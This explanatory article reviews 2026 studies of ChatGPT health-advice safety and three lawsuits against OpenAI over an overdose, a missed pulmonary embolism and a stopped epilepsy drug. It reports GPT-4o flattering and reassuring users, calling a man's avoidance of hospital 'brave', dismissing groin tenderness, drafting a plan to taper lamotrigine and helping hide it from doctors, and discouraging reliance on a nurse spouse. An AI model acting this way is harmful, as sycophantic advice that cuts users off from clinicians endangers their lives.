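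An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse that the company welcomed independent research and keeps updating the model, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. That objection has some force. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), the study's prompts required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four lettered answers, even if it would normally ask a question first, and to state how confident it was. Patients at home would not set those conditions, and a chatbot's safest response is often to ask a question.

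To test the effect of format, that paper ran 17 scenarios on five leading models, once in the exam style and once as ordinary messages from a patient, and also repeated the original procedure. It concludes that the format accounts for part of the failure rate. But the exam style could also make a model look better than it is, because a clinician who writes a tidy case has already picked out the facts that matter, while a frightened patient may leave out the most important one. The 52% also comes from only the emergencies among the 60 cases, so it covers far fewer separate illnesses than the 960 replies might suggest.

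Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Oxford, published in 2026, in which members of the public used chatbots to judge symptoms. A trial like this can catch failures that tests using written cases miss, such as a user leaving out a symptom or misunderstanding the advice. The physician Sumant Ranji discussed it alongside the Mount Sinai test in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Ranji expects the models to improve but thinks human clinicians are currently better at real-world triage.

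The largest of these studies, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), used existing conversations. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026 and included 15,555 conversations about health. The study is about ordinary ChatGPT, not the ChatGPT Health product.

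Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the reply included adequate safeguards. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. The share of health conversations rated high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6 in every country. Between 33 and 48% of conversations about symptoms and existing illnesses were high-risk, compared with 8 to 12% of those about general health information.

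One author read 100 conversations from each country to find out what was going wrong. Gemini had rated 128 of the 400 (32%) as high-risk, a much higher share than in the full set, so the sample is a better guide to the kinds of faults than to how common they are. In 61 of the 128, ChatGPT gave wrong or harmful advice or left out a warning, and in 56 it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. In one conversation, it advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease.

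The author found a specific fault in all 128 conversations, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella take as support for Gemini's ratings. This support is weak because someone who examines a conversation already labelled dangerous will usually find something wrong with it. They do not mention any check by a clinician.

They then had Gemini rate some of the conversations again, this time with a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier chats, such as an illness or a medicine. This was possible for 5,657 conversations, which were already riskier than average.

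| Country | High-risk, all health conversations | High-risk, smaller set, without user history | High-risk, smaller set, with user history |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

Fitness advice changed the most. An exercise plan that looks fine for a healthy adult can be dangerous for someone who has just had surgery. Some of the increase may come from the method, since a rater who has just read a list of a person's illnesses is likely to see more danger. ChatGPT also may not have had access to those earlier chats when it replied. Still, in the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually already disclosed the problem, in the same conversation or an earlier one. They reported that ChatGPT used such details to adjust its tone and content without adding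 a warning or a referral. This suggests that connecting medical records may not be enough to make answers safer.

None of these percentages is an injury rate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had no information about anyone's health afterwards, and Ramaswamy and colleagues used invented patients. An unsafe reply hurts someone only if that person acts on it, or fails to act because of it, and nothing prevents the harm in time. Multiplying a fifth of conversations by 300 million weekly users would therefore not show how many people are harmed. The donors were also crowdworkers who agreed to sell their chat histories, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young men.

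The study's most surprising result is that the high-risk share rose with newer models in all four countries, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.1. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though the study had few conversations with that model. The rise doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's claims of steady improvement, because the two kinds of evidence measure different things. On HealthBench, every model answers the same questions. In real use, people may bring harder questions to a model they trust more, and a model that refuses less has more chances to say something dangerous. Longer conversations also give Gemini more replies in which to find a bad one. The donated chats end in February 2026, three months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, so they can't be used to check the company's claims about that model.

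## The lawsuits of 2026 over an overdose, a missed embolism and a stopped epilepsy drug

In 2026, two bereaved families and one survivor sued OpenAI in San Francisco over health advice from GPT-4o. Their cases supply what the studies of unsafe replies lack: people who came to harm, and long records of what ChatGPT had told them. But a complaint gives only one side of a dispute, and lawyers choose which messages to quote from months or years of chat. (Other suits accuse ChatGPT of encouraging suicide or delusions, a different kind of harm.)

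### Samuel Nelson

Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student in California, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025 while home for the summer. His parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued on 12 May 2026.

His mother gave his chat logs to the news site SFGate, whose story the AI Incident Database reproduces. On 19 November 2023, he asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant sold as a supplement, would get him high, and said he didn't want to overdose. ChatGPT refused to discuss it and told him to see a health professional. He replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

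That was six months before GPT-4o came out. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), his parents allege that an updated model began coaching him in 2024 and suggested drugs to suit the experience he wanted. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a statement from the family's lawyers, alleges that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous mix of substances on the day he died. The lawyers say ChatGPT also told him to go to a dark, quiet room and never advised him to get medical help.

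Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT warned him. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* says the advice allegedly came "without warning of risk". Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports that ChatGPT did call the mix risky, and that the parents allege more narrowly that it never told him the mix could kill him.

Nelson also pushed for the answers he got. DoubleBlind's *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose* quotes him asking for "actual numerical answers" and telling ChatGPT not to dodge the question. He had anxiety and depression and seems to have used drugs partly to treat them, so he might have overdosed without a chatbot. The toxicology report also found alcohol, which was not part of that day's advice as his lawyers describe it, so it matters whether he had told ChatGPT he was drinking.

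Still, he had wanted to avoid an overdose from the start, and he trusted ChatGPT. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) quotes him assuring his mother that it "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet. A clear warning that the mix could kill might well have stopped him.

### Scott Winters

On 13 July 2025, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor living in Florida, survived a massive pulmonary embolism (blood clots blocking the lungs' arteries). He sued on 22 July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes notes from his hospital records and many of his exchanges with GPT-4o.

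Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 they diagnosed him with an overgrowth of bacteria in his small intestine and chronic inflammation of the prostate. When he asked GPT-4o about a numb thigh that October, it listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was giving him a daily schedule for supplements. His lawyers allege that it had by then stopped advising him to see a professional. But they also write that it failed "in many instances" to direct him to urgent care, which implies that it sometimes did.

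On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell and asked GPT-4o about Parkinson's disease. It mentioned a neurologist in passing, then gave its own analysis. Four days later he became so dizzy that he had to abandon a sermon. An emergency crew examined him and told him he appeared stable. He took leave and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner.

GPT-4o attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a fault in the nerves that control heart rate and blood pressure. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk, so he lay on the floor and sent a photograph showing how far he was from his chair. GPT-4o explained how to scoot back to it. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

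Hours before the embolism, he reported a tender groin, and GPT-4o replied that this was "not something dangerous". Most clots that reach the lungs form in the deep veins of the legs or pelvis, and sitting still for weeks makes them more likely. Groin tenderness in a man who had hardly moved for five weeks was a reason to see a doctor that day.

The hospital records support part of Winters's case. One doctor wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)." Occupational therapists noted "unreliable, inaccurate, and/or incomplete information from ChatGPT". He had therefore told staff about the chatbot while he was a patient, about a year before he sued.

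The records are less clear about what caused the embolism. His doctors concluded that it developed because he moved too little, which would make GPT-4o's advice to stay in the recliner part of the cause. They also thought smaller embolisms might explain his earlier symptoms. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks. If so, he had clots before he started staying in the recliner, and GPT-4o mainly delayed their discovery, though sitting still could have made them worse. The emergency crew did not find the clots on 8 June either, but the crew saw him only once, while GPT-4o kept receiving reports of new symptoms for another five weeks.

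### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since her youth. Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that her medicines became less effective around 2021 and she began to have seizures almost daily. She went on disability leave from Amazon and rarely left home. She started using ChatGPT in 2023, and by 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it in Chinese.

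The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 of the messages, so the public evidence is not limited to what her parents' lawyers selected. In one exchange, Wan asked whether she could cut up her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT said she "absolutely" could, called this "self-initiated dosage adjustment" and claimed that some doctors tacitly permit it. Several medical professionals told the newspaper that they had never heard the term.

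That exchange was about an antidepressant, but the suit is mainly about lamotrigine, which she took to prevent seizures. Amazon laid her off in late 2025, and she was desperate for another job. GPT-4o then drafted a plan to stop the lamotrigine within weeks. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that she then cut her dose from 400 mg towards zero and that ChatGPT reassured her about warning signs. Doctors said the reduction was unsafe and could trigger seizures. Dupré quotes a message in which ChatGPT urged her to "persevere" even if her speech was slow and her sleep poor.

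In early February 2026, Wan was on the phone to her father when the line went silent. She died that month, and her parents sued on 27 October. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), citing the family's law firm, reports that the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Doctors use this term when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly and they can find no other cause. SUDEP often but not always follows a seizure, so Dupré's statement that Wan "died of a seizure" is more definite than the finding.

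SUDEP also kills people who take their medicine as prescribed, and Wan's frequent seizures had already put her at risk. Stopping an anti-seizure drug adds to that risk, and she died soon after reducing hers. The timing makes a link likely but can't show that she would have lived if she had stayed on lamotrigine. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim.

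### What long conversations add

The bromide patient could have got his idea from a single answer. Nelson, Winters and Wan consulted ChatGPT for a year or more, which gave more chances for harm from its sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and reassure the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy comes partly from training, because people often give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, and training on those ratings makes such replies more common.

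Winters's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission was about an update from late April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Winters's worst exchanges came in June and July, so the admission doesn't cover them. If his lawyers quote those exchanges fairly, withdrawing the update did not solve the problem.

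Mistakes can also build on each other, since earlier messages affect later replies. Once "dysautonomia" was in Winters's chat, ChatGPT could use it to explain every new symptom. Doctors can cling to a wrong diagnosis too, but a second doctor may start afresh. ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI had switched on by default, carried details about Winters into new chats, including his health problems and his faith. GPT-4o combined the two, telling him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail" and describing his recovery exercises as a form of worship.

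The length of the record also makes it harder to blame the advice on bad luck or a badly worded question. The Swiss patient's doctors published one vague question and one reply. According to his lawyers, Winters repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was sure he didn't need a doctor, and it could have told him to see one each time.

The most worrying messages discouraged users from involving people who might have caught the mistake. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped her hide the lamotrigine plan from her doctors. When Winters said he had been unable to explain his condition to his wife, a registered nurse, GPT-4o called explaining it "an impossible ask". The day after his embolism, it told him that her advice to attend the rehabilitation programme "may not be safe for your unique situation". Winters's lawyer, Meetali Jain, told the New York Times that the chatbot was "a wedge" between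 the user and the people around him, according to Quartz (2026).

Some of these ideas came from the users. Wan suggested cutting the pills in secret, and Winters suggested withdrawing from other people to recover. That weakens the charge that ChatGPT manipulated them, but it fits sycophancy well, because ChatGPT went along with ideas that a friend or a doctor would probably have objected to.

### The legal claims

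The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the Winters case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. Nelson's parents had made much the same claim ten weeks earlier.

The plaintiffs in both suits argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Winters's lawyers list sycophancy, memory and humanlike language among the defects. If the court accepts this theory, he has to prove that the defect was a substantial factor in his injury, but not that OpenAI was careless. He also claims negligence, which does require proof of carelessness.

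Winters's lawyers also claim failure to warn. Besides the disclaimer in OpenAI's terms, ChatGPT carried a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The lawyers call the notice inadequate. They have a point, since a general notice is weak protection when ChatGPT has just told a man that his particular symptom isn't dangerous.

All three suits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that Wan's parents base this accusation on the schedule for reducing her lamotrigine. Winters's lawyers use the licensing law to support a negligence claim. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law, the breach caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim was among the people it protects. OpenAI would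 then have to show that it took due care. Showing that OpenAI broke the licensing law is the difficult step, because the court would have to decide that a company practises medicine when its software writes medical advice.

Nelson's parents and Winters also rely on a newer California law, which bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed human professional. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, after Nelson's death and Winters's embolism but before Wan was harmed. Winters's lawyers argue that GPT-4o implied it had a licence by sounding authoritative and drawing on his medical history. This is a broad reading of the law, and they do not quote GPT-4o calling itself a doctor.

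Winters makes eight claims. One is invasion of privacy, on the theory that GPT-4o interfered with his freedom of thought. Another is that Altman personally took charge of safety work before GPT-4o's release and rushed it. Parts of the complaint seem to come from other cases. Winters argues that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which has little to do with an embolism, and he asks for damages that California reserves for the estates of people who have died. His lawyers could fix both problems by amending the complaint.

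Nelson's parents and Winters are seeking damages and want OpenAI to pause its health products. Winters would let ChatGPT Health resume once independent auditors find it safe. He also wants the court to make OpenAI destroy GPT-4o, end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help, and build in refusals that users cannot bypass when they ask about diagnosis or treatment.

### Copyright and the Model Spec

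Wan's parents also cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. It separates firm rules, which apply whatever anyone asks, from defaults that others can change. The parents argue that OpenAI made copyright refusals a firm rule but left medical advice as a default. Winters's lawyers similarly argue that if ChatGPT can refuse to reproduce song lyrics, OpenAI could have made it stop in a medical emergency.

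The 2025 versions of the Spec support the parents on the ranking, since they list respect for creators' rights among the firm rules and regulated advice among the defaults. But under that default, the model should offer medical information without giving regulated advice, and suggest a professional when appropriate. The Spec also tells models not to be sycophantic. A plan to stop an epilepsy drug without a doctor's knowledge goes against both instructions, so the parents may have a better argument if they say that GPT-4o failed to follow the Spec, rather than that the Spec allowed what it did.

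A firm ban on discussing diagnosis or treatment would also be broader than a rule against reprinting songs, and it would block many harmless answers and some that tell people to go to hospital. In Nelson's first exchange, ChatGPT refused, as a strict rule would require, and he left without learning anything about the danger. A rule against helping people stop prescribed drugs without their doctor would be narrower and would have covered Wan's case.

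### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Futurism that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to The Next Web. It added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions is an oversimplification. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports the same position. OpenAI's position is fair on causation, since Nelson was already using drugs and Wan was already seriously ill, but it does not explain why GPT-4o gave Winters a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

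In the Nelson case, OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that the exchanges took place on "an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", and that it had continued to improve responses in sensitive situations. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, but soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again after many complained about losing it. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT before making the statement, on 13 February 2026, more than eight months after Nelson died and seven months after Winters's embolism.

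Wan died while GPT-4o was still available. OpenAI already knew about Nelson by then. SFGate had published his story in January 2026, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1370* records that the company responded with condolences and said it was strengthening safety. Retiring GPT-4o protects later users, but it is a poor response to Wan's parents.

Nor does a newer model guarantee safer advice, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of donated conversations suggests.

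As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling or a settlement in any of the three suits.
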